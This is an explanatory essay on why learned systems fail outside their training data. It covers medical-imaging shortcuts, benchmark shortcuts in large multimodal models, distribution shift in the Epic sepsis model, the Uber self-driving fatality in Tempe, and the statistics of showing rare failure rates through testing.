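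Early COVID-19 models were an extreme case of the same problem. Developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and of uninfected patients from another, so every difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks this way, and also on a second dataset in which all the images came from one region of Spain. In both cases, the networks had an AUC above 0.99 on held-out images from the same dataset. On the other dataset, the AUCs were 0.70 and 0.76, so the networks lost about half or more of their advantage over guessing.

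The researchers then swapped the left-right markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. The predicted odds of COVID-19 shifted with the marker, and by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) also concluded that such models had probably learned irrelevant features. There is no sign that many patients were harmed. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that clinical use of the models was probably "rare or nonexistent".

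Data from elsewhere exposed the pneumonia and COVID-19 shortcuts, but might not have exposed a problem that researchers found in the 1990s. They were trying to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of their programs learned rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains that this pattern really was in the records, because patients with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A model that used the pattern to decide on admission could send home the people who most needed that treatment.

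A held-out test, even one from another hospital with the same practice, would have scored the asthma predictions as correct, because the asthma patients in it had also received intensive care. The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the researchers chose logistic regression, a simpler method with one visible weight for each feature. Although they knew several ways to correct a network's treatment of asthma, they worried that it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed, for instance about pregnant women.

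### Identical training, different rules

In the asthma records and the unbalanced pneumonia data, the wrong rule scored better on the test than the right one, so any model trained on them would tend to learn it. In other cases the two rules score the same, and chance decides which one a model learns. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied this situation. Let $R(f)$ be the average loss of model $f$ on data like the training data, and $R_{\min}$ the lowest value the training method can reach. The models that developers cannot tell apart by their test scores are roughly

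$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{\, f : R(f) \le R_{\min} + \delta \,\}$$

for some small $\delta$. Underspecification means that this set contains many models that behave differently elsewhere. Rules A and B in the X-ray example would both belong to it.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences by repeating the same training with different random seeds, numbers that fix arbitrary choices such as the starting values of the parameters. They trained 50 networks on the photograph collection ImageNet, and all scored close to 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the test images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A network's score on the ordinary test was a poor guide to its score on the pixelated one.

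Researchers trained ten versions of a model that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The versions differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. The researchers also compared two versions' calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The two were calibrated almost identically on the four familiar camera types but clearly differently on the new one.

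The evidence on skin type is weaker. Ten versions of a model for skin conditions varied more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. For most types, the extra variation could have been chance, because the groups were small. It looked systematic for only one type, which had 798 cases. D'Amour and colleagues call this analysis exploratory.

A developer could therefore train two copies of a model, find that they score the same, and release the one that does worse on a clinic's new camera. Evidence about how one copy behaves outside the test set also does not automatically apply to another copy trained the same way. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays*, DeGrave's team examined hundreds of models in its audit because randomness in training can produce a range of models.

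### Large models in 2025 and 2026

Large language models, and multimodal models that take images as well as text, learn from far more data than these older networks. But researchers have found that their scores on medical tests still depend partly on hints that would not help a patient. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on published medical questions with images. On the set from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 80.9% with the images and 67.6% without them.

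Some of those questions can reasonably be answered from the text. The researchers therefore picked out 175 that, according to clinicians, require the image, and tried several versions of them. GPT-5 scored as follows, where random guessing would give 20%:

| Version of the 175 questions | Without the image | With the image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Options in a different order | 32.0% | 70.9% |
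| All wrong options replaced by irrelevant ones | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Without the image, GPT-5 still did better than guessing, but not after the researchers replaced the wrong options. It must have relied largely on hints from how the original options fitted together. With the image, reordering the options didn't reduce its accuracy, and irrelevant options made the questions easier, as they would for a person. GPT-5 evidently used the images when it had them, so its problem is milder than that of a network that relies on the hospital's metal token. But the headline score of 80.9% still overstates how well it reads medical images.

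*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading models of the time on six widely used tests, three of them medical, with the images removed. The models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy on average. This somewhat overstates the problem, because it includes lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 80% with images would score about 50% by tossing a coin, which is 62.5% of its original accuracy.

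Another experiment in *Mirage* trained a small text-only language model on the questions and answers from a large chest X-ray test. Without seeing any X-rays, the model beat all the leading multimodal models in the comparison on held-out questions, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. The held-out questions came from the same source as the training questions, so they contained the same hints.

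Asadi and colleagues also asked leading models 200 questions about missing images, and the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When asked for a diagnosis from a missing image, Gemini 3 Pro often included urgent conditions such as a heart attack or melanoma. A patient whose photograph failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis.

Shortcuts can affect text questions too. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 68 medical exam questions, both as written and with the correct option replaced by "None of the other answers". All six were less accurate on the altered questions. DeepSeek-R1, which works through problems at length before answering, fell least, from 93% to 84%, and Llama 3.3 70B fell most, from 81% to 43%. Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops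 as a sign of pattern matching. That is plausible, but the altered questions may simply be harder, because the model has to reject every other option without seeing the right one. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in each question, but the study did not measure doctors' scores on the altered questions, so it can't separate the two explanations.

The newest models in these experiments date from late 2025, so the figures may not hold for later ones. Gu and colleagues found that newer generations performed modestly better, even under their harder conditions.

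### What the remedies catch and miss

All of these experiments are stress tests, which use inputs chosen to probe a particular behaviour. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish three kinds. Testers can compare results across groups, such as people with different skin types, use data that differ from the training data in a known way, or change one thing in an input and see whether the output changes when it shouldn't. Stress tests have exposed most of the wrong rules described here, but testers first have to suspect the right feature. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency-department X-rays from ward X-rays with 100% accuracy. Zech and colleagues found out why only by looking through the images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with black and white reversed.

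Even a known shortcut is hard to remove from a test. The makers of MMMU-Pro, one of the six tests in *Mirage*, had already filtered out questions that text-only models could solve. Without images, GPT-5.1 still answered 829 of the 1,730 questions correctly. That is 48%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Test makers often look for such questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 generally did worse when told this than when they left the image out without saying so, so the check misses some questions that can be answered without the image.

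Asadi and colleagues propose instead to delete every question that any of the compared models gets right without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three tests, and it seems to overcorrect. On the cleaned version of a microscopy test with five options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, which is below chance. Deleting questions that a model got right by luck leaves a set on which it was unlucky. The researchers warn against treating the new scores as absolute.

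Data from several hospitals can help developers test and train models. Testing on images from a new hospital exposed much of the pneumonia and COVID-19 problem, but such tests can miss cues that work at every hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex in both of their datasets. If infection rates differ between men and women in the same way in both, a model that uses sex will do well in both. Training on images from several hospitals can also create a shortcut, as it did when pneumonia rates differed between hospitals. Balancing those rates removed the gap between internal and external scores, but developers can only balance differences they know about.

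Interpretability methods are meant to show what a trained model responds to. DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect the output. The highlighted parts included the left-right markers, the image edges and the diaphragm. Such maps show where a model responds but not which feature there it responds to, so a highlighted lung doesn't prove that the model has detected disease. The team therefore also trained a second kind of network to redraw uninfected patients' X-rays to look infected, and infected patients' X-rays to look uninfected. The redrawn images showed changes in the lungs as well as in the markers, so the diagnostic networks could have been using real signs of disease alongside the shortcuts.

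This work requires many images. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers, told the Allen School that a system might seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems became clear only over a large number. Reading a large model's written reasoning cannot replace this work, because in *Mirage* the models' accounts of images they had never received looked no different from their accounts of images they had.

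A more thorough option is to use a model that people can read in the first place. Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients with a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature:

$$\text{risk score} = \beta_0 + f_1(\text{age}) + f_2(\text{asthma}) + \dots$$

It also has a few terms for pairs of features. Each $f$ is a curve that a doctor can look at, and the one for asthma wrongly showed lower risk. An expert can redraw a curve or set it to zero without retraining the rest of the model. The model also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care was again the cause. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the 1990s team had not known about the chest-pain pattern, because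 none of its readable rules happened to cover it. A readable model can therefore miss a pattern that a neural network trained on the same records has learned.

In that comparison, the readable model was no less accurate than two methods that are harder to interpret, with an AUC of 0.86 against their 0.85. But its 46 inputs, such as age and blood pressure, all mean something to a doctor. A doctor would learn nothing from a curve for the brightness of one pixel in an X-ray, so this remedy suits patient records much better than images. For X-rays, researchers have tried to influence what the network learns, for example by including recordings of where radiologists look, as *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026) describes.

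Many developers would argue that larger and more varied training data will reduce the problem, and there is evidence for this. D'Amour and colleagues compared their ImageNet networks with larger ones first trained on about 300 million images. On photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings, pairs of the smaller networks disagreed on 51% of the images, and pairs of the larger ones on 25%. This somewhat overstates the larger networks' advantage, because they all started from the same pretrained copy. In the pneumonia study, the network trained on two hospitals' images had the highest AUC in Indiana, 0.815, against 0.725 and 0.756 for the networks trained on one hospital's images, although the margins of error overlap. It may therefore have been the best of the three models, even though its internal score was misleading.

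Geirhos and colleagues argue that more data alone does not remove shortcuts, because very large datasets still contain systematic biases. More data does seem to help when it includes cases in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as pneumonia patients whose X-rays lack the portable mark. But a million more records of asthma patients who received intensive care would only strengthen the wrong rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Correcting that rule from data alone would require records of similar patients who did not get that care, and Caruana and colleagues point out that it is usually unethical to change patients' treatment just to collect better data.

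## Unfamiliar and rare situations

Even a model that has learned a sensible rule can fail when the data it receives in use differs from its training data, for example in a hospital with different patients or on a street in a new city. Engineers call this difference distribution shift.

### What can change

Let $X$ be the input, such as an X-ray, and $Y$ the right answer, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. The joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ gives the frequency of every combination of the two. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines distribution shift as any change in it:

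$$P_{\text{train}}(X,Y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(X,Y)$$

There are two ways to split a joint distribution into factors:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

Here $P(Y \mid X)$ is the probability of an answer given the input. Researchers name the kinds of shift after the factor that changes.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the answer, $P(Y \mid X)$, does not. A stop sign half covered in snow is still a stop sign, but a detector trained on clean signs may miss it. Similarly, a model that reads X-rays may fail on images from a new brand of scanner. A model that had learned the relation perfectly for every input would be unaffected. But training fits the model only where there are examples, so its outputs for other inputs are extrapolations that nobody has checked.

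In prevalence shift, the answers change in frequency, but each disease looks the same as before. Suppose developers train a model where 10% of patients have a disease, and a clinic uses it where only 1% do. Bayes' theorem gives the correction, with $\pi$ as the share of patients who have the disease:

$$\text{odds}_{\text{use}} = \text{odds}_{\text{train}} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{use}}/(1-\pi_{\text{use}})}{\pi_{\text{train}}/(1-\pi_{\text{train}})}$$

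If the model gives a patient a 50% chance of having the disease, the odds are 1. The formula lowers the odds to 1/11, so the patient's real chance in the clinic is about 8%. A clinic can make this correction without retraining the model, as long as it knows its own disease rate and nothing else has changed.

In concept shift, the same input calls for a different answer. A driver at an empty junction may usually turn right on red in most of the United States, but in New York City only where a sign allows it. In medicine, concept shift happens when experts revise the criteria for a diagnosis. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls it the most severe form of shift. Nobody can detect it from the inputs alone, because they may look the same as before. When the definition of a disease changes, somebody may have to relabel the old records, which *Causality matters in medical imaging*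 (2019) describes as tedious and time-consuming.

Training on simulated data introduces another difference, called sim-to-real shift. Developers often need simulations because they can't safely collect real examples of a child running into traffic. But simulated children may move too smoothly, and simulated sensors may lack the noise of real ones. Simulations can also misrepresent how often situations occur or how people respond to the car.

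Several shifts often occur together. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) describes two sets of skin images, one from US clinics and one from Australia and New Zealand, that differed in technology, patients, disease rates and season. The causes are hard to tell apart. If a model's rate of positive results suddenly rises, the hospital may have sicker patients or a new scanner. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) explains that recalibrating the model for a higher disease rate would be right only if the patients are sicker.

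It is also hard to guess which changes will matter. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* looked for shifts across several hospitals. Two had switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, an obvious candidate, but the switch produced no detectable shift. At another hospital, the data shifted when staff changed how many of two other blood tests they ordered. Models built at academic hospitals also worked at community hospitals, but not the other way round.

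A model's performance can also decline over time at the same site. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* tested a sepsis model trained on intensive-care records from 2008–2010 on patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, of whom about 11 had sepsis, the model missed one more case than before and raised seven more false alarms. That decline is modest for such a long gap, but *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) summarizes the literature as showing that most clinical models lose a substantial part of their effectiveness within years.

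### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, whose patient-record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built it using more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, for which Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

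Researchers at the University of Michigan's health system then tested it on 27,697 of their own patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays in 2018 and 2019. The AUC was 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays in which sepsis occurred, a sensitivity of 33%. It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the alerts were correct, so a doctor would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model flagged just 183 cases of sepsis in which clinicians had not given timely antibiotics.

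The two AUCs measured different things, so distribution shift may not explain the whole drop. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and discarded scores from after the intervention. The model also took antibiotic orders as an input, so a high AUC could partly reflect doctors' existing suspicions of infection. Singh said that Epic's analysis used a different definition but was not wrong. Nobody has determined how much of the gap came from the definition and how much from Michigan's patients.

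*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the original model's AUC in outside tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The COVID-19 pandemic then changed the mix of patients at hospitals everywhere. Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 because there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) considered distribution shift a possible cause.

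Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different kind of model and can be retrained on each hospital's own records, which is a direct answer to distribution shift. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it locally. They ran the original model on the same patients and set both to catch 60% of sepsis cases:

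| | Original model | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version is clearly better, but it still raised three to seven false alarms for every correct one. The threshold it needs also depends heavily on the hospital. A threshold of 14 out of 100 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could catch the same share with a threshold of 37. Michigan would have missed more patients using Emory's threshold. The model also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. The study therefore left out 10–30% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site, so the model's true sensitivity was lower than 60%.

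In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group. They kept the scores hidden from clinicians so the alerts could not influence treatment. For the same model and the same patients, the AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85, depending on which of three established definitions of sepsis they used.

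Their results also show how much an AUC depends on the mix of patients. Under the definition used in training, the AUC was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of all encounters were with people the department sent home, few of whom had sepsis. These people are easy to rank below a patient with sepsis, so including them raises the AUC. The 2021 Michigan study covered only admitted patients, so its AUC of 0.63 cannot be compared directly with the newer overall figures.

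Local retraining seems to have helped, but the studies cannot show how much because they did not include an untuned copy of the second version for comparison. According to Epic, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version, without the improvement, in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second.

### The death in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system, was operating within the conditions Uber had set. The street was dry and lit, the car was on a mapped route, and night driving was allowed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. Lidar, which appears in the table below, measures distance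 with laser pulses.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What the system took her for | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle (radar) | No prediction |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object (lidar) | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between nowhere and the left lane |
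| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The sensors detected her in good time, about 350 feet away, but the system never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. The system needed at least two positions to work out where something was heading, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that she was crossing. When a classification lasted long enough, the system predicted that she would move as such objects usually do, which for a vehicle or bicycle meant travelling along its lane.

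At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system planned to steer around the woman. By 1.2 seconds, she was fully in the car's path and the plan no longer worked. Avoiding her now required harder braking than the system was allowed to use. Uber had programmed a one-second pause for such cases, to keep false alarms from causing violent braking and to give the human operator time to take over. The operator was looking down, and the car's video showed that she had done so for much of the trip. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The system was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

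A rough calculation shows how much the lost history mattered. At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away. With the strongest braking Uber allowed (7 metres per second squared, built up gradually), it needed about 42 metres to stop. A correct prediction at that moment would therefore have been just early enough for the car to stop, and one at 4.2 seconds would have left plenty of room.

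The NTSB's documents do not describe how Uber built every module, but the shifting classifications are typical of a learned component. A person walking beside a bicycle in the middle of a road at night has some features of a pedestrian and some of a cyclist, and the training data probably contained few examples of either in that position. The shifting classifications led to a death mostly because of ordinary design decisions. Engineers decided that the system should discard an object's history when reclassifying it, assign no goal to unknown objects, and wait a second before emergency braking. They also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking during tests, partly because its radar could interfere with Uber's.

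The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* found that the design of Uber's system "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", which was also a decision, or at least an omission. The system could predict such a crossing from a person's movement, but only if it consistently classified that person as a pedestrian. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, their operators had reported people crossing mid-block, and Uber trained its operators for such crossings. An ordinary hazard analysis should have caught this failure, so it is weak evidence that learned systems fail in ways nobody could foresee. It is better evidence that conventional code must allow for errors by the learned component, especially classifications that change from one moment to the next.

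After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when it reclassified the object, and removed the one-second pause. It then replayed the recorded sensor data through a later version. According to Uber, that version correctly classified the woman 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The later version also included other changes and classified her correctly, so the replay does not show that keeping the history alone would have saved her.

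### Why rare situations can dominate the risk

Because training lowers an average loss, it gives little weight to situations like this one. Sorting the training examples by kind of situation shows how little:

$$L = \sum_k p_k\, \ell_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of training examples that belong to kind $k$, and $\ell_k$ is the average loss on them. Suppose a kind makes up one in a million examples and the model gets all of them wrong. Correcting all of these errors lowers the average error by one in a million, the same as reducing the error from 1% to 0.9998% on a kind that makes up half the examples.

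Neglecting rare cases does little harm as long as they stay rare and mild. The National Academies committee points out that errors increase when the mix of cases changes, for example when a hospital for military veterans adopts a model trained at a university hospital. In driving, rare cases can also be dangerous, and there may be very many kinds of them.

Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation on the road, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average. The car then meets some odd situation every 1,000 miles. Suppose it crashes 1% of the time in each kind, but only once per 10 million miles of ordinary driving. Odd situations then cause a crash every 100,000 miles, 100 times as often as ordinary driving does. But each kind causes a crash only once in a billion miles, and eliminating ten kinds would prevent only a thousandth of these crashes.

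Collecting examples of every kind is slow. After 10 million miles, the car has met about 10,000 odd situations, but many were repeats. The chance that a given kind has not yet appeared is about $e^{-1}$, or 37%, so about 3,700 kinds are still missing from the data.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Real developers do not know how many kinds exist or how common each one is, but they can calculate the Good–Turing estimate without this information. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing.

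Suppose a team has recorded $n$ cases and sorted them into kinds. Take one case out and check whether its kind still appears among the others. If it does not, that case would have been a surprise to someone who had seen only the rest. This happens exactly when the kind occurs once in the whole record. If $N_1$ kinds occur once, then $N_1$ of the $n$ cases would have been surprises, so a reasonable estimate of the chance that the next case is of an unseen kind is

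$$\hat{P}_{\text{new}} = \frac{N_1}{n}$$

The algebra agrees. If cases arrive independently and kind $k$ has probability $p_k$, the probability that none of the $n$ cases is of kind $k$ is $(1-p_k)^n$. The expected chance that the next case is of an unseen kind is therefore

$$E[P_{\text{new}}] = \sum_k p_k (1-p_k)^n$$

A kind occurs exactly once with probability $n\,p_k(1-p_k)^{n-1}$, because any of the $n$ cases could be the one. Adding this up over all kinds and dividing by $n$ gives

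$$\frac{E[N_1]}{n} = \sum_k p_k (1-p_k)^{n-1}$$

Corresponding terms in the two sums differ only by a factor of $(1-p_k)$, which is very close to 1 for a rare kind. On average, the estimate is too high by at most $1/n$.

In the example with 10,000 equally common kinds, about 3,680 would occur exactly once among the first 10,000 odd situations. Dividing 3,680 by 10,000 gives an estimate of 37%, which matches the true share of unseen kinds.

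Suppose a fleet has logged 20,000 unusual events of 1,400 kinds, 600 of which have occurred only once. The chance that the next unusual event is of a new kind is about 600/20,000, or 3%. If the fleet logs 200 unusual events a day, about six of them should be of a new kind.

The estimate depends on how finely people sort the events. A team that counts "person with bicycle" as "pedestrian" will find fewer new kinds of event than a team that separates them, even though a network may respond to the two very differently. The estimate also holds only if future cases come from the same distribution, so a figure from Phoenix may be far too low for a snowy city. It does not measure the chance of an accident, because a system may handle a new kind of event well or, as in Tempe, fail on a familiar one.

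### Whether people handle the unfamiliar better

People seem to need far fewer examples. A learner can pass a driving test after tens of hours of practice, and most drivers would brake for someone carrying a mattress across the road even if they had never seen that before, because they know what people and mattresses are from the rest of their lives. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator in Tempe would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the force of the impact.

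That crash is a poor example of an ability only humans have, however. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the situation on a closed course with a standard Volvo of the same model and a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car's ordinary automatic braking either avoided the dummy or greatly reduced the speed of the impact. People are also not always attentive, and most of their crashes happen in familiar situations, so a system can be worse than an alert driver in strange situations and still crash less overall.

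*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) cites a comparison over 25.3 million driverless miles in which Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in the same areas. The totals could not be so low if unfamiliar situations often made its cars crash in those cities. But the comparison does not separate familiar situations from unfamiliar ones, so the advantage could come entirely from never being tired, drunk or distracted. The miles are also concentrated in a few places, with more than 90% of the about 116 million miles in Jang's own dataset coming from three metropolitan areas.

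In medicine, the hope rests partly on foundation models, large models trained on broad data that developers then adapt to particular tasks. But *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that such models for patient records routinely lose substantial performance when they move to another institution. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found the same problem in older kinds of network used on chest X-rays. It compared several designs across datasets, and none was consistently robust. The loss in performance depended more on the pair of datasets than on the network.

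Doctors are an imperfect standard because they miss sepsis too. When Epic's second version caught a case, its alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, depending on the health system. Those hours may matter a great deal to a patient, but Wong and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

Simulation can supply more examples of rare situations. A developer could use the Tempe recording to generate thousands of crossings with different clothing, lighting and walking speeds, and give them as much weight in training as ordinary traffic. Similarly, *RadEdit* (2023) used an image generator to alter medical images and test how models respond to changes in scanners, patients and the appearance of disease.

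Simulation should help most with known kinds of event that are too rare or dangerous to collect, and much less with unseen kinds. In the fleet with 600 kinds seen once, it could turn each example into a thousand, but the 3% chance of meeting a new kind would remain unless the simulator also produced kinds that nobody had recorded. A generator may produce some of these, because it can combine familiar elements in new ways. Its pedestrians would still behave according to its makers' assumptions or its training data, and a model could learn to rely on that behavior.

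People probably still handle unfamiliar situations better than AI systems do, but the best driving system may already be safer than people in cities where it has driven a lot. A better test would compare a system's first months in new cities with its record in established ones. Jang tried to predict a new city's risk from its similarity to cities where Waymo already drives. The data covered only four cities, and Jang calculated that it would take about twelve to show whether a learned measure of similarity improves such predictions, though Waymo already operates in more than that.

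## How much testing would show that a system is safe enough

Engineers who cannot inspect a learned component, or list every situation it will meet, can still run the system and count its failures. The rarer the failures need to be, the longer they must run it.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ on each of $n$ independent trials. It completes all of them without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this to 5%:

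$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \;\Rightarrow\; n\ln(1-p) = -2.996 \;\Rightarrow\; p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The last step uses $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, which holds when $p$ is small. If the true probability of failure were above $3/n$, $n$ tests without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time, so statisticians call $3/n$ the 95% upper bound. A program that detects all 300 strokes in a test could therefore still miss one stroke in 100. Its true miss rate could also be much lower, because the test gives only an upper limit.

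The same rule applies to hours of operation. Setting the infusion pump's formula, $e^{-\lambda t}$, to 5% gives an upper bound of $3/t$ on the failure rate $\lambda$. Confirming aviation's limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour would take 3 billion failure-free hours. One machine would need about 342,000 years, and 1,000 copies running in parallel would need 342. If one failure occurs, the 3 in the bound becomes 4.7, so the testers need another 1.7 billion hours.

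Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher than that, a fleet would have to drive $3/(1.09 \times 10^{-8})$, or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing a 20% improvement would take roughly ten billion miles, because small counts can easily differ by 20% by chance.

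### Why testing cannot confirm one failure in a billion hours

In 1993, two pairs of researchers considered whether engineers could avoid the 3 billion hours of testing. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no statistical method makes this possible. For example, extrapolating from how the failure rate falls as programmers remove faults gives only weak evidence, because it uses a trend over thousands of hours to predict the failure rate over billions.

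Another idea was redundancy. Suppose two teams write separate programs for the same task, each program fails in one hour out of 30,000, and the system fails only if both fail in the same hour. If the failures are independent, the system fails with a probability of about $1.1 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour. Testers could check each program alone in 90,000 hours, which is feasible with many machines. But if just one in a thousand of the first program's failures coincides with a failure of the second, the pair fails 30 times as often as calculated. To confirm the calculated rate, testers would have to run the pair for about 3 billion hours, and redundancy was meant to avoid a test that long.

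Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They used Bayesian statistics, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and new evidence updates it. Suppose a tester starts with no idea of the failure rate and treats every value of $\lambda$ as equally plausible. After $t$ hours without a failure, the tester's belief about $\lambda$ has the density $t e^{-\lambda t}$. The probability of another $s$ hours without a failure is then

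$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda s}\, t e^{-\lambda t}\, d\lambda = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

With $s = t$ this is one half, so a system that has run for 10,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 10,000 without failing. A tester who concludes after those hours that the failure rate is $10^{-9}$ must be relying almost entirely on other evidence, such as the quality of the development work. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that any such evidence was strong enough.

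Both arguments concern conventional software, so the limit is not unique to machine learning. Aviation's safety record suggests that flight software is often much more reliable than anyone could have shown before it flew. But code reviews and proofs give engineers much less evidence about a learned component, so they depend more on testing.

Driverless cars have an easier target than aircraft. At 25 mph, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, roughly 270 times aviation's limit for a single catastrophic failure condition. A large fleet can drive enough miles to test a rate that high, but it will be carrying passengers long before the test is complete.

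### Waymo's record

Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Waymo compares their crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It counts crashes regardless of fault and injuries to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other cars.

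Waymo's crash counts come from reports it must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The human crash rates come from police reports and traffic estimates for the same counties, and exclude freeways. Waymo then gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because dense areas tend to have more crashes per mile.

| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
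|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
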